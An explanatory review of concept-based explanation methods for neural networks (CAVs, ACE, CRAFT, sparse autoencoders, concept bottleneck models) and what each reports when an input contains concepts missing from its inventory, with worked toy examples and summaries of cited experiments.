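# Concept-based explanations of inputs that match no known concept

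## Concept inventories and the inputs that fall outside them

A concept-based explanation explains a neural network's output in terms that people already use, such as "stripes", "wheel" or "legal text". A researcher or an algorithm first draws up a list of concepts and ties each one to a pattern in the network's internal activity. For every later input, the method works out which of these concepts are present and how much each contributed to the output. Because the list is fixed, eventually an input contains something that isn't on it. Most methods still return an explanation in that case, using only the concepts on the list.

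*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) opens with such a case, though for another purpose. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heat map, the older kind of explanation, colours the pixels that most influenced the output, but the viewer still has to guess what about the marked region mattered. CRAFT, the method that the paper introduces, shows which concepts mattered as well as where they appear. The two most influential were "dirt", common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear while clearing snow from a driveway.

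The authors add that the right concept would have been the astronaut's trousers, which probably never appeared in the network's training data. They think the network processed the suit as ski pants, and they may well be right. But CRAFT builds its list of concepts for a class from pictures that the network gives that label, and it can explain a picture only with concepts from that list. The explanation would look the same whether "ski pants" described what the network computed or was just the nearest entry to something quite different.

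A network computes its output in layers, and the activation, written h, is the vector of numbers that one layer computes for one input. A concept inventory is a fixed list of concepts, each tied to a direction, a cluster or a detector in the space of possible activations. A concept score states how strongly a concept is present in one input. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. A concept attribution is the amount that a concept is supposed to have contributed to the output. A concept can have a high score and no attribution, as when dirt is plainly present in a picture but doesn't affect the label. A missing concept is anything in an input that has no entry in the inventory.

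### How inventories are made

The first concept-based method started from examples that a person supplies. To define "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, run pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The vector perpendicular to the boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV), and moving an activation along it should make the represented input "more striped". Their test, TCAV, measures the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times against fresh random pictures, and keep only concepts whose results stay consistent.

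Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) build the concept inventory into the classifier. In the design from Koh and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the model first predicts a set of human-specified concepts, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A user can correct a wrong concept and see how this affects the label. The original version needs concept annotations for the training images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes later versions that don't need them, for instance because a language model proposes the concepts. The predicted concept scores can also carry information about things outside the named concepts, which then affects the label. This is called leakage.

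Other methods discover concepts without labels. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, which cuts the pictures of one class into segments at several resolutions, runs each segment through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. Each cluster becomes a concept, and TCAV then ranks the concepts by importance. For police vans, the top concepts include the tyre and the police logo. ACE drops a segment as an outlier if there are too few similar segments to form a cluster, so if a patch of grass appears in only one police-van picture, the inventory has no entry for grass.

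Clustering assigns each segment to exactly one concept, while non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows mixtures. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, which stacks the activations from many positions in many pictures into one large table and approximates it by the product of two smaller ones. The first holds concept directions, and the second holds the amount of each concept at each position. No entry may be negative, so concepts cannot cancel each other, which favours directions that correspond to parts of things. CRAFT uses the same factorisation on the activations of image crops. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps the directions fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts that come closest to the picture's activation.

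A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this at a larger scale, and researchers apply it mostly to language models. It is a small network with two layers. The first turns an activation into a much longer vector of "features", and the second approximates the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions. The SAE is trained on unlabelled activations. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes it, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature values, so that only a small fraction of the features are active for any one input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) mentions an "ambitious dream" for the technique, which is a complete list of a model's features that could be used to guarantee that the model will not do certain dangerous things. Such a list would include every concept the model represents.

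### What the inventory leaves over

One equation covers these inventories:

h = Dc + r

Here the dictionary D is a table in which each column is one concept's direction in activation space, and the vector c holds the concept scores. Dc is the part of the activation that the inventory can rebuild, and the residual r is the rest. Suppose a layer has three units and the inventory has two concepts, "dirt" along the first unit and "ski pants" along the second. An input with activation h = (2, 1, 3) gets the scores c = (2, 1) and the residual r = (0, 0, 3). The explanation lists dirt and ski pants in a ratio of two to one but omits the residual, which is the largest part of the activation.

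Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the discovery methods all choose D and c to make r small over some collection of inputs, but under different constraints. Clustering allows only one non-zero entry in c, NMF allows no negative numbers, and an SAE allows only a few active entries. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, include CBMs in the same framework. CBM scores are also non-negative, so the activations that an inventory can express form a cone between its concept directions. They also warn that small changes in an SAE's size or training can produce a very different dictionary with a similar reconstruction error. This means an entry missing from one SAE may well exist in another.

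CAVs and CBMs compute scores directly from h and never reconstruct it, so the r in the equation is unknown unless someone computes it separately.

The residual matters because the network goes on using it. Zhang and colleagues write this out for the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the activation with weights w and a constant b:

output = w·Dc + w·r + b

The first term splits into one contribution per concept, and these are the concept attributions. The second belongs to no concept. Kůr and colleagues note that, in general, attributions made this way describe the reconstructed prediction, which the network would have made from Dc and which may differ from its actual prediction. They prove that if the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activation by at most a factor L, the average error in the output is at most L times the average reconstruction error. Both averages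 run over a chosen distribution of inputs, so a small average error on one dataset does not guarantee a small error on an input from elsewhere. For a single input, the same reasoning gives a gap of at most L times the length of r, but using this bound requires measuring r for that input.

Even for ordinary inputs, r is not near zero. On ten classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, Fel and colleagues report a relative reconstruction error for ResNet50 of 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with clustering, using inventories extracted from those same classes. This means, roughly, that the residual was more than half as long as the activation for pictures that the inventory was made from. A large residual is therefore informative only in comparison with what is usual. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) accounts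 for the residual by reserving an extra subspace, at right angles to every concept, for whatever the concepts leave over. The contributions then add up to the network's actual output.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Machine learning has an older literature on inputs that a system was not built for. An in-distribution (ID) input resembles the data used to build the system, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, which it should reject rather than label as a dish.

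An input can differ from the old data in two ways. Under semantic shift, its content is of a new kind, as with the selfie. Under covariate shift, the content is familiar but its style or quality has changed, as in a sketch or a blurred photograph of a known dish. Many popular tests mix the two, but Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, separate them for classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They use pictures from other categories of the larger ImageNet collection for semantic shift, and corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of the original classes for covariate shift. Formal definitions also differ slightly. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift with the distribution of inputs held fixed, while Yang and colleagues point out that inputs from new classes also look new, which fits selfies better.

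These definitions concern class labels, which don't determine whether an inventory lists the concepts in an input. A police van belongs to a known class but can have an object on its roof that no inventory lists, while an animal from an unknown class may consist entirely of listed parts.

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known categories correctly while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Ordinary classifiers assign every input to a known category. In *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, Sun and Dong (2023) give the example of a classifier trained only on handwritten 0s and 1s, which will label a 2 as one or the other. The usual final step, the softmax, turns the network's scores into probabilities that sum to one over the known classes, leaving no probability for "none of these".

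Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its standard form. Picture a linear classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs. Its boundary is a plane, and everything on one side of the plane counts as "dog", without limit. A raccoon that lands on that side, far from any dog in the training data, gets the label because nothing stops the label from spreading. The authors call the space far from all known data open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there. They measure the danger as a fraction:

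open space risk = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog")

Both volumes are measured inside a large ball that also contains the dog examples, since otherwise they would be infinite. A good open-set classifier keeps the sum of this risk and its ordinary error on the training data low. The proposed remedy adds a second plane, which confines "dog" to less than a half-space and can exclude the raccoon. The paper presents its exact formula as one possibility among several. Its lasting idea is that assigning any label far from the data carries a risk of its own, however accurate the classifier is on familiar examples.

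The same applies to concepts, because a CAV comes from this sort of linear classifier. Half of activation space counts as "striped", and an activation far out on that side scores high even if it resembles none of the striped examples supplied. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, instead define a concept by nearness to examples. Their concept density adds up an activation's closeness to the positive examples and subtracts its closeness to the negative ones. The density is about zero when the activation is far from both sets, but also when its closeness to each set balances out, so density alone cannot distinguish an activation unlike anything supplied from a borderline case.

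### Three ways to fall outside

An input that fits the inventory badly can do so for different reasons, and they call for different responses.

An inventory gap occurs when the network represents the new thing but the inventory has no entry for it. The grass that ACE discards is probably an example. ACE drops it because its activations lie apart from those of the clusters, which means the network represents it differently. In the equation, h then has a component along some direction that D does not contain. Part of that component usually ends up in r, but known concepts can absorb the rest. In the earlier toy layer, a spacesuit might produce the activation (0, 2, 2). It would score 2 on "ski pants", though no ski pants are present, and leave a remainder of (0, 0, 2). If the new direction lies inside the cone of the old ones, the inventory can absorb the whole component and r can be zero.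 An inventory gap can in principle be fixed, because the activations contain something that a new entry could represent.

A network gap is worse because the network itself barely represents the new thing. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) describes tests of ImageNet classifiers on microscopy images and on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class. The classifiers scattered the pictures over many unrelated labels, and the activations showed no stable common pattern of the kind that cats, dogs and cars produce. According to the paper, the networks may still extract useful visual features from such pictures, but those features do not form a single concept. Lengthening the inventory does little good in that case, since there is no consistent direction for "rangoli" to name. An explanation in terms of "petals" and "grid", for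 example, might even be a fair description of what the network computed.

Finally, every concept in the input may be on the list, but in a combination that the earlier data never contained. Ghorbani and colleagues made such inputs by pasting pieces showing a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they examined, the classifier assigned more than 80% of these images to the class that the pieces came from. A list of concepts would be accurate for such an image but would omit what a person notices first, that the parts do not form an object. The residual can be close to zero here, because the unusual feature is the pattern in c.

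A new combination of concepts can make even the scores unreliable if a trained encoder computes them, as in an SAE. *TimeSAE* (2026), a paper on explaining time-series models, observes that training encourages the encoder to recover the right concepts on inputs like the training data, but nothing ensures that it does so on other inputs. To address this, the method recombines concepts from familiar inputs, decodes the new mixture into an artificial input, encodes that input again, and penalises any difference between the result and the original mixture.

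The astronaut could belong to any of these. The network may have a usable representation of spacesuits that the "shovel" inventory lacks, or it may have none, and dirt with padded trousers under a black sky is an odd combination either way. The two concepts that CRAFT returned are not enough to tell which of these applies.

### New to the network or new to the inventory

In a concept-based explanation, an input can be out of distribution with respect to the data that trained the network or the data that produced the concept inventory, and the two datasets often differ. ICE and ACE build an inventory from pictures of a single class, and 50 pictures were enough in the ACE experiments. A picture of another class is then outside the inventory's distribution even when it is typical of the network's training data.

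Methods that use labelled concepts have a wider mismatch, because they depend on whichever datasets happen to have concept labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, call such a dataset the probe dataset and note that it is typically not the training set. They explained one scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Because the network was the same in both cases, "plaything" and "road" reflect the choice of probe data at least as much as anything about hockey arenas. The researchers also labelled 123 individual units of the network by the concept each responds to, and 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. Differences in content may be part of the reason, since dogs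 appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations hold only for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset, and recommend choosing a probe dataset close to the network's training data.

Conversely, an inventory can include a concept that the network hardly represents. Kim and colleagues consider it a strength of CAVs that the examples need not come from the network's training data, and in some of their experiments they used about 30 pictures from a search engine. Someone could do the same with rangoli. The inventory would then have a direction and a score for rangoli, even though the network hardly represents it.

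## What each method reports when no concept fits

When an input matches no concept in the inventory, the most useful explanation would be an empty list or "none of these". Whether a method can return either depends on the formula it uses to turn an activation into concept scores.

### Sensitivities and nearest clusters

TCAV does not measure whether a concept is present. It measures how the network's score for a class would change if the input had a little more of the concept. For a concept with vector v, Kim and colleagues compute the directional derivative

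S(x) = ∇f(h) · v

where f is the part of the network that turns the activation h into the class score, and ∇f(h) lists how fast that score changes with each unit of h. The derivative exists for practically every activation. Nothing in the formula compares h with the examples that defined the concept, so a microscopy slide has a sensitivity to "striped" just as a zebra does.

The clearest case is the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum, f(h) = w·h + b, and its gradient is w everywhere. S(x) therefore equals w·v for every input, whether it is a zebra, a slide or random noise. In earlier layers the derivative varies with the input, but it still describes how the score would respond if the input changed, not what the input contains.

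The significance test works on whole classes, so a concept can pass it and still have no bearing on one odd picture. Kim and colleagues keep a concept only if its TCAV scores, over the repeated trainings, differ reliably from 0.5, the value at which the concept raises the class score as often as it lowers it.

They also use concept vectors in two ways that come closer to measuring presence. The first is a relative CAV, which comes from a classifier that separates examples of two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair. An activation's position along that vector indicates which concept it is closer to, but even a picture of a truck, which has no hair, gets a position. The second is to sort pictures by cosine similarity, which is h·v divided by the lengths of h and v. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first. Some picture always comes first, even if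 every similarity is low. The similarity is more informative than the ranking, because any part of h that the concept doesn't cover adds to the length of h and brings the similarity closer to zero.

Nearest-cluster assignment has the same problem in a simpler form, because some concept is always nearest, even if none fits. ACE discards outlying segments while it builds the inventory. To test whether the resulting concepts mattered, however, Ghorbani and colleagues split 1,000 new pictures from the same 100 classes into segments and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar example. A patch of grass in a new police-van picture would count as asphalt, or as whichever other concept was nearest.

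The assignments were useful on familiar classes, where the five most important concepts restored about 80% of the classifier's original accuracy, and removing them caused errors on more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. These averages can't show which segments were assigned to the wrong concept. A simple remedy would be to apply the outlier rule again at this stage and leave distant segments unassigned.

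### Fitting a fixed set of directions

For a new picture, CRAFT chooses the concept amounts c that minimise

½ ‖h − Dc‖², with every entry of c at least 0

This non-negative least-squares problem always has a solution. The solution is all zeros only if no concept direction has a positive inner product with the activation h, since adding a little of any concept that did would reduce the error. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues assume non-negative activations, and the factorisation makes the concept directions non-negative too. The inner product is then zero only if no unit is active in both the activation and the concept. That is unlikely in a layer with hundreds of units, so CRAFT will almost always find some amount of some concept.

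When no concept fits, the amounts assigned to the listed concepts may all be small, which would be a useful warning. Ranking the concepts, or rescaling the amounts to add up to 100%, removes that warning. For example, if "dirt" is the only listed concept present, rescaling turns a trace of it into 100%, even though the activation is mostly something unlisted.

CRAFT's importance scores also leave out the residual, the part of the activation that the listed concepts don't capture. To compute the scores, Fel and colleagues multiply the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation from the reduced amounts, and run the rest of the network on it. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output that involves that concept, alone or in combination with others. Every rebuilt activation has the form Dc, with no residual added, so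 the scores describe how the network responds to reconstructions.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE can return an empty list, but this depends on how it enforces sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compare two common designs. The older one computes its feature values as

c = ReLU(W(h − p) + q)

Here W is a table of encoder weights, p and q are constants learned during training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is active only if its weighted sum exceeds its threshold. If no feature is active, c is zero, and the SAE reconstructs the activation as p, the same vector for every such input.

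Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, show something close to this in medical images. They trained an SAE of this older kind on an image classifier's activations and, for each class, listed the 20 features with the highest average values on training images. They then selected unfamiliar images that the classifier labelled with high confidence even though the features they examined for that class were barely active. A clinician who did not know which images were unfamiliar described what the familiar ones shared, such as the opening from the stomach to the intestine, and singled out the unfamiliar image because it lacked these signs.

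A reader of that explanation would have had good reason to distrust the label. But Chhetri and colleagues chose the images for their low feature values, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often it does. Low values on one class's features also don't show whether other classes' features were active.

The newer design, the Top-K SAE, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

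c = TopK(W(h − p))

Gao and colleagues, who trained a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4, prefer this design because it lets them choose the number of active features, k, directly. Their code also removes negative values, which could leave fewer than k features, but they note that the k largest values are almost always positive if k is reasonable. The explanation therefore has about the same number of entries for every input, including one that resembles nothing in the SAE's training data.

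Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this rule. During training, they keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so one input can use more features than another. After training, they replace the batch rule with a single threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest value kept in each of a number of batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the threshold stops an input's features from depending on which other inputs are in the batch.

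The resulting SAE activated one feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs that activated few features were the marker that opens every text, whose activation contains little information. A Top-K SAE would use as many features on that marker as on a dense sentence. An SAE with a threshold can return a short list of features for an unfamiliar input, but it isn't guaranteed to.

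In an extreme case, the Top-K list hardly depends on the input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses layers in which a large component common to all inputs dominates the activations. This component adds a nearly constant amount to each feature's score, depending on how well the feature lines up with it. The differences between inputs are too small to change the order, so the Top-K rule selects essentially the same features every time. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, 99.2% of the features would never be active.

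### Concept bottleneck models

A CBM scores its concepts with sigmoids. As *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* sets out the design, an encoder processes the image, a linear layer computes one number a for each concept, and the sigmoid turns that number into a probability:

σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), each concept has its own sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to one as softmax scores do. They can all be close to zero, which indicates that no listed concept is present. The model still predicts a label, because the final classifier accepts any vector of scores. If the classifier is linear and all the scores are zero, its bias terms alone determine the label, so every such input gets the same one.

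Even a correct report that a concept is absent can be a poor basis for a label. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) describes a test using pictures of two types of cartoon robot. One clue to a robot's type is whether its feet are pointed or flat, and there are five varieties of each shape. The training pictures contained only six of the ten varieties, and the concept list had one entry for each of those six. In the test set, 40% of the robots had feet of an unlisted variety, so for them the correct answer to every foot concept was "no".

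The researchers then replaced all of the model's concept scores with the true values. The model classified 92% of the robots with listed feet correctly, but only 77% of those with unlisted feet. With a single concept for pointed or flat feet, the figures were 93% and 91%. Accuracy on unlisted feet was therefore about 14 percentage points lower with the six concepts, because correctly marking all six absent doesn't indicate whether the feet are pointed. Since the researchers supplied the true values, the result doesn't show whether the model's own detectors would have responded to unlisted feet.

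Some CBMs have no score that means "absent". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes one design that measures how well an image matches each concept's wording and then standardises the scores, so zero means average for the training data. An image unrelated to every concept might get a row of negative scores, which the final classifier still treats as evidence. The paper also describes hard CBMs, which use yes-or-no concepts to limit leakage. With a cut-off at 0.5, an uncertain score of 0.51 becomes a plain "yes".

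Asking a language model fixed questions works in much the same way. Skirzyński and colleagues point to systems in which a developer writes a list of questions, a language model picks an answer to each from fixed options, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. The questions are the inventory, so the answers can't record a danger that no question covers.

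### Half-spaces without an outer edge

Like a CAV, a linear detector in a CBM accepts half of activation space, with no outer edge. If the detector computes a = w·h and reports σ(a), an activation with w·h = 1 scores σ(1) = 0.73. Multiplying that activation by ten raises the score to σ(10) = 0.99995, although the new activation may lie far beyond every example of the concept. Moving the activation any distance at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

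SAE features have the same shape, except that their values keep growing where a sigmoid levels off. Gao and colleagues avoid the effect of scale by rescaling every activation to length one before the SAE encodes it, so an activation multiplied by ten gets the same scores as the original. Because the total length is fixed, a large unfamiliar component also lowers the scores of the known features. The Top-K rule still picks k features from these lowered scores.

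The region-based method of Crabbé and van der Schaar uses a concept density that falls to zero away from the examples, rather than a half-space that extends forever. But to decide whether a concept is present, they train a support vector classifier. If it uses a Gaussian kernel, a common measure of closeness, its output approaches a constant far from all examples. Every remote activation then gets the same answer, "present" or "absent", depending on the sign of that constant.

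A detector can also respond to the wrong thing at moderate distances. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of training pictures in which wings always appear against a blue background. Even with correct concept labels, the detector may learn to treat the blue as evidence for "wings". A picture of empty sky could then score high for "wings".

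Checking whether the predicted concepts can occur together may not reveal that some are wrong. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tests models on combinations of parts that were absent from their training data. The models sometimes inferred a concept from the other parts of the object instead of from the relevant part. The wrong values still satisfied the rules about which concepts can occur together, as one would expect if the models had filled in what usually accompanies the other parts.

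### Two inputs with the same explanation

The table compares the simplest version of each method on two inputs to the toy layer from the previous section. In that layer, "dirt" lies along the first unit, d1 = (1, 0, 0), and "ski pants" along the second, d2 = (0, 1, 0). Input A has the activation (1, 0.5, 4), and input B has (2, 1, 0). The clusters are centred on d1 and d2, the SAEs and detectors use d1 and d2 as their weights, and the class score for TCAV is twice the first unit's activation plus the second unit's activation.

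| Method | Input A: (1, 0.5, 4) | Input B: (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV derivative | dirt 2, ski pants 1 | dirt 2, ski pants 1 |
| Nearest cluster | dirt | dirt |
| Non-negative least squares | dirt 1, ski pants 0.5 | dirt 2, ski pants 1 |
| Top-K SAE with k = 1 | dirt 1 | dirt 2 |
| ReLU SAE with threshold 1.5 | none | dirt 0.5 |
| CBM sigmoids | dirt 0.73, ski pants 0.62 | dirt 0.88, ski pants 0.73 |

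As percentages, the least-squares scores are 67% dirt and 33% ski pants for both inputs, although the concepts leave no residual for B and a large one for A. The squared length of A is 1 + 0.25 + 16 = 17.25. The concepts account for 1.25 of it, and the other 16 (93%) is residual.

Only the ReLU SAE returns nothing for A, and it does so because the first two entries of A are below the threshold. The third unit has no effect, so an activation of (2, 1, 100) would produce the same output as B. An encoder could learn to respond to the third unit, for example by switching off "dirt" when that unit is large, but only if its training data made that useful.

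B's explanation could be wrong even though it fits perfectly. Suppose the network has no separate representation of spacesuits and processes them with the same units it uses for dirt and ski pants. A spacesuit could then produce exactly (2, 1, 0). A large residual can serve as a warning about inputs like A, but no calculation on this layer's activation can distinguish that spacesuit from real ski pants in the dirt.

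### Misfit in the activation and misfit in the attribution

The residual is the part of A that the inventory fails to describe. How much of the network's decision the inventory fails to explain depends on what the network does with the residual, not just on how large the residual is.

Suppose a class score, or logit, is a weighted sum of the three units with weights (2, 1, 0). For A, the logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 2.5. Dirt contributes 2 and ski pants 0.5, so the concepts account for the whole logit, even though they miss 93% of the activation. The third unit has zero weight for this class, so an attribution that leaves it out is exactly right.

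If the weights are (2, 1, 0.5) instead, the logit becomes 4.5. The concepts still contribute 2.5 and the residual contributes the other 2, so the attribution misses 44% of the logit, although the activation and its concept scores haven't changed. The two sets of weights could belong to two classes in the same network. For the same input, the explanation would then be complete for one class and miss 44% of the logit for the other.

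A small residual can also have a large effect on the logit. For an activation of (2, 1, 0.5), the residual makes up only 5% of the squared length. With weights (2, 1, 10), it contributes 5 of the 10 points in the logit, as much as both concepts together.

CRAFT's importance scores would not reflect any of these differences. Computed on A alone, with a linear output like this one and weights of 2 and 1 on the first two units, the scores are 94% for dirt and 6% for ski pants. B gets the same percentages, and the weight on the third unit does not affect the scores.

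Experiments on language models show the same separation. Gao and colleagues replaced an activation inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature SAE and measured how well the model still predicted text. The reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the performance on a common measure that compares the damage with the damage from setting the activation to zero. But setting the activation to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. They also found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation, so the part the SAE left out matters far more than the 98.2% suggests.

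The two kinds of misfit tend to rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues found that, among SAEs of one design with a fixed number of active features, the loss in prediction fell in a regular way as reconstruction error fell. But the relationship differed between designs. At the same reconstruction error, Top-K SAEs disturbed the model's predictions less than the others did.

Bussmann and colleagues found a similar gap on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They compared their BatchTopK SAE with a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at all three sparsity levels they tried, with about 16, 32 and 64 active features per input. It did less damage to the model's predictions at 16, but more at 32 and 64. At those two levels, choosing by reconstruction error alone would have meant picking the worse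 SAE for explaining the output.

These are averages over ordinary text. For a single unfamiliar input, the residual may point in a direction the network rarely uses or in one that dominates its output, and the residual's length doesn't indicate which.

### Do the reported concepts match the image?

The formulas show that most methods will return concepts even when none fit. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the returned concepts describe an unfamiliar input. They trained Top-K SAEs on several layers of a vision transformer that had been trained to classify ImageNet images. Each SAE had 2,048 features and kept 128 of them active in the earlier layers and 384 in the later ones. GPT-5.5 wrote a short label for each feature, such as "spiders on a spider web", based on the training images that activated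 it most strongly.

The test used 200 familiar images, 200 with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. For each image, the researchers took the three most active features in each layer and used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each feature's label applied to the image. They measured the share of labels that applied and the share of layers in which at least one of the three labels applied.

Labels fit the familiar images more often than the images in either shifted set. The difference was largest in the later layers, where features tend to represent objects and other high-level content. Because the SAEs had a fixed number of active features, the lists for unfamiliar images were as long as those for familiar ones.

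The result for covariate shift is more surprising, because suitable features should have existed for much of the images' content. The images were corrupted photographs, photographs taken under unusual conditions, and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. An unfamiliar style was apparently enough to bring other features to the top. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang report a related failure in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, which studies networks that learn their own concepts. Concepts learned on one kind of image often fail to carry over to another, even when the task stays the same. The paper's datasets include handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers.

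GPT-5.5 was instructed to reject a label only if it clearly did not describe the image, so the test probably missed milder mismatches and overstated agreement for all three sets. The semantic-shift images came from eight datasets that include handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical images of COVID-19 patients. Labels written for ordinary photographs could hardly fit those images, and the difference might have been smaller if the test had used only unfamiliar animals and plants.

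A mismatch can also come from the label. GPT-5.5 wrote the labels from familiar images, so a feature that responds to thin lines spreading from a centre might have been labelled "spiders on a spider web". If it then responds to cracked glass, the feature is behaving consistently and only its label is too narrow. The effect on readers of the explanation is the same, since they see only the label, but someone repairing the inventory would need to change only the label, not add a new concept.

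Karmacharya and colleagues also caution against locating the problem in the later layers, because disagreement there may result from differences earlier in the network. They name the fixed number of active features as a limitation, since some images need fewer concepts than others. They also derive a detection score from these features by comparing an image's whole pattern of feature values with the usual pattern for its predicted class, without relying on the labels.

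## Whether the network itself registers something new

A concept-based method starts from the activation, so it can only describe differences that the network has computed. Sometimes the network computes very few differences between a new kind of input and a familiar one, because it can tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. They plotted the activations from the layer before the output along their two main directions of variation, and the activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats.

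Another detector, which measures how far an activation lies from the known classes, had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher familiarity score to a random familiar input than to a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

As with rangoli, a longer inventory would help little here. If the overlap extends to the other directions, a concept vector trained on pictures of dogs will score about as high for cats as for dogs.

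### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes a general account of what changes in a network when its input is something new. In ordinary tables of measurements, a new category often stands out as an outlier. For example, someone who knows only two species of iris would notice a third by its much shorter petals. Looking for outliers among the activations of deep networks had worked poorly, but a cruder signal, the largest logit (the highest of the network's class scores), worked well. If even that score is low, the picture probably shows something new.

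According to the familiarity hypothesis, this signal works mainly because familiar features are absent, not because new ones are present. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which Dietterich and Guyer treat as separate features. Suppose most features respond to the presence of some learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel. A new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer features are strongly active and the highest logit tends to drop, even if the network has no feature for the new object itself.

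Part of the evidence comes from counting strongly activated features. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and tested it on all ten. About 10 features had activations above 1 for pictures from the known classes, compared with about 6 for pictures from the new classes. On a map of the activations, the known classes formed six clusters and most of the new pictures fell in the middle.

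A difference in backgrounds might also explain the count. To find out which features respond to the object, the researchers used PASCAL photographs that come with an outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses, as new. In pictures of the known classes, they blurred the object, left the background sharp and compared the activations before and after. A feature that weakens under blurring signals the object's presence, and one that strengthens signals its absence. Either kind can have a positive or negative weight for a class, which gives four types of feature.

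| Feature type | Response to blurring | Weight for the class | Effect of blurring on the logit | Logit lost in one new picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | weaker | positive | lowers it | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | stronger | negative | lowers it | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | weaker | negative | raises it | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | stronger | positive | raises it | 0.05 |

If the hypothesis is right, a new object should lower the logit much as blurring does, through positive presence and negative absence features. For the picture that the detector rated most novel, the last column shows how far each feature type pulled the logit below its usual value. Positive presence features account for 6.2 of the 7.5 points lost, and for virtually all the variation in the novelty score across the 857 pictures of new objects. In the pictures that the detector rated least novel, these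 features were more active than usual for the predicted class, presumably because the new objects shared parts with known ones.

This suggests that, in a concept-based explanation, an unfamiliar object will often produce weak scores for the listed concepts rather than a distinctive pattern of its own. Weak scores are a warning sign that readers can't see when the scores are shown as percentages.

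The blurring experiment tracks only what reaches the logit, so it would miss a feature with zero weight. It therefore doesn't show that the network lacks features for new things.

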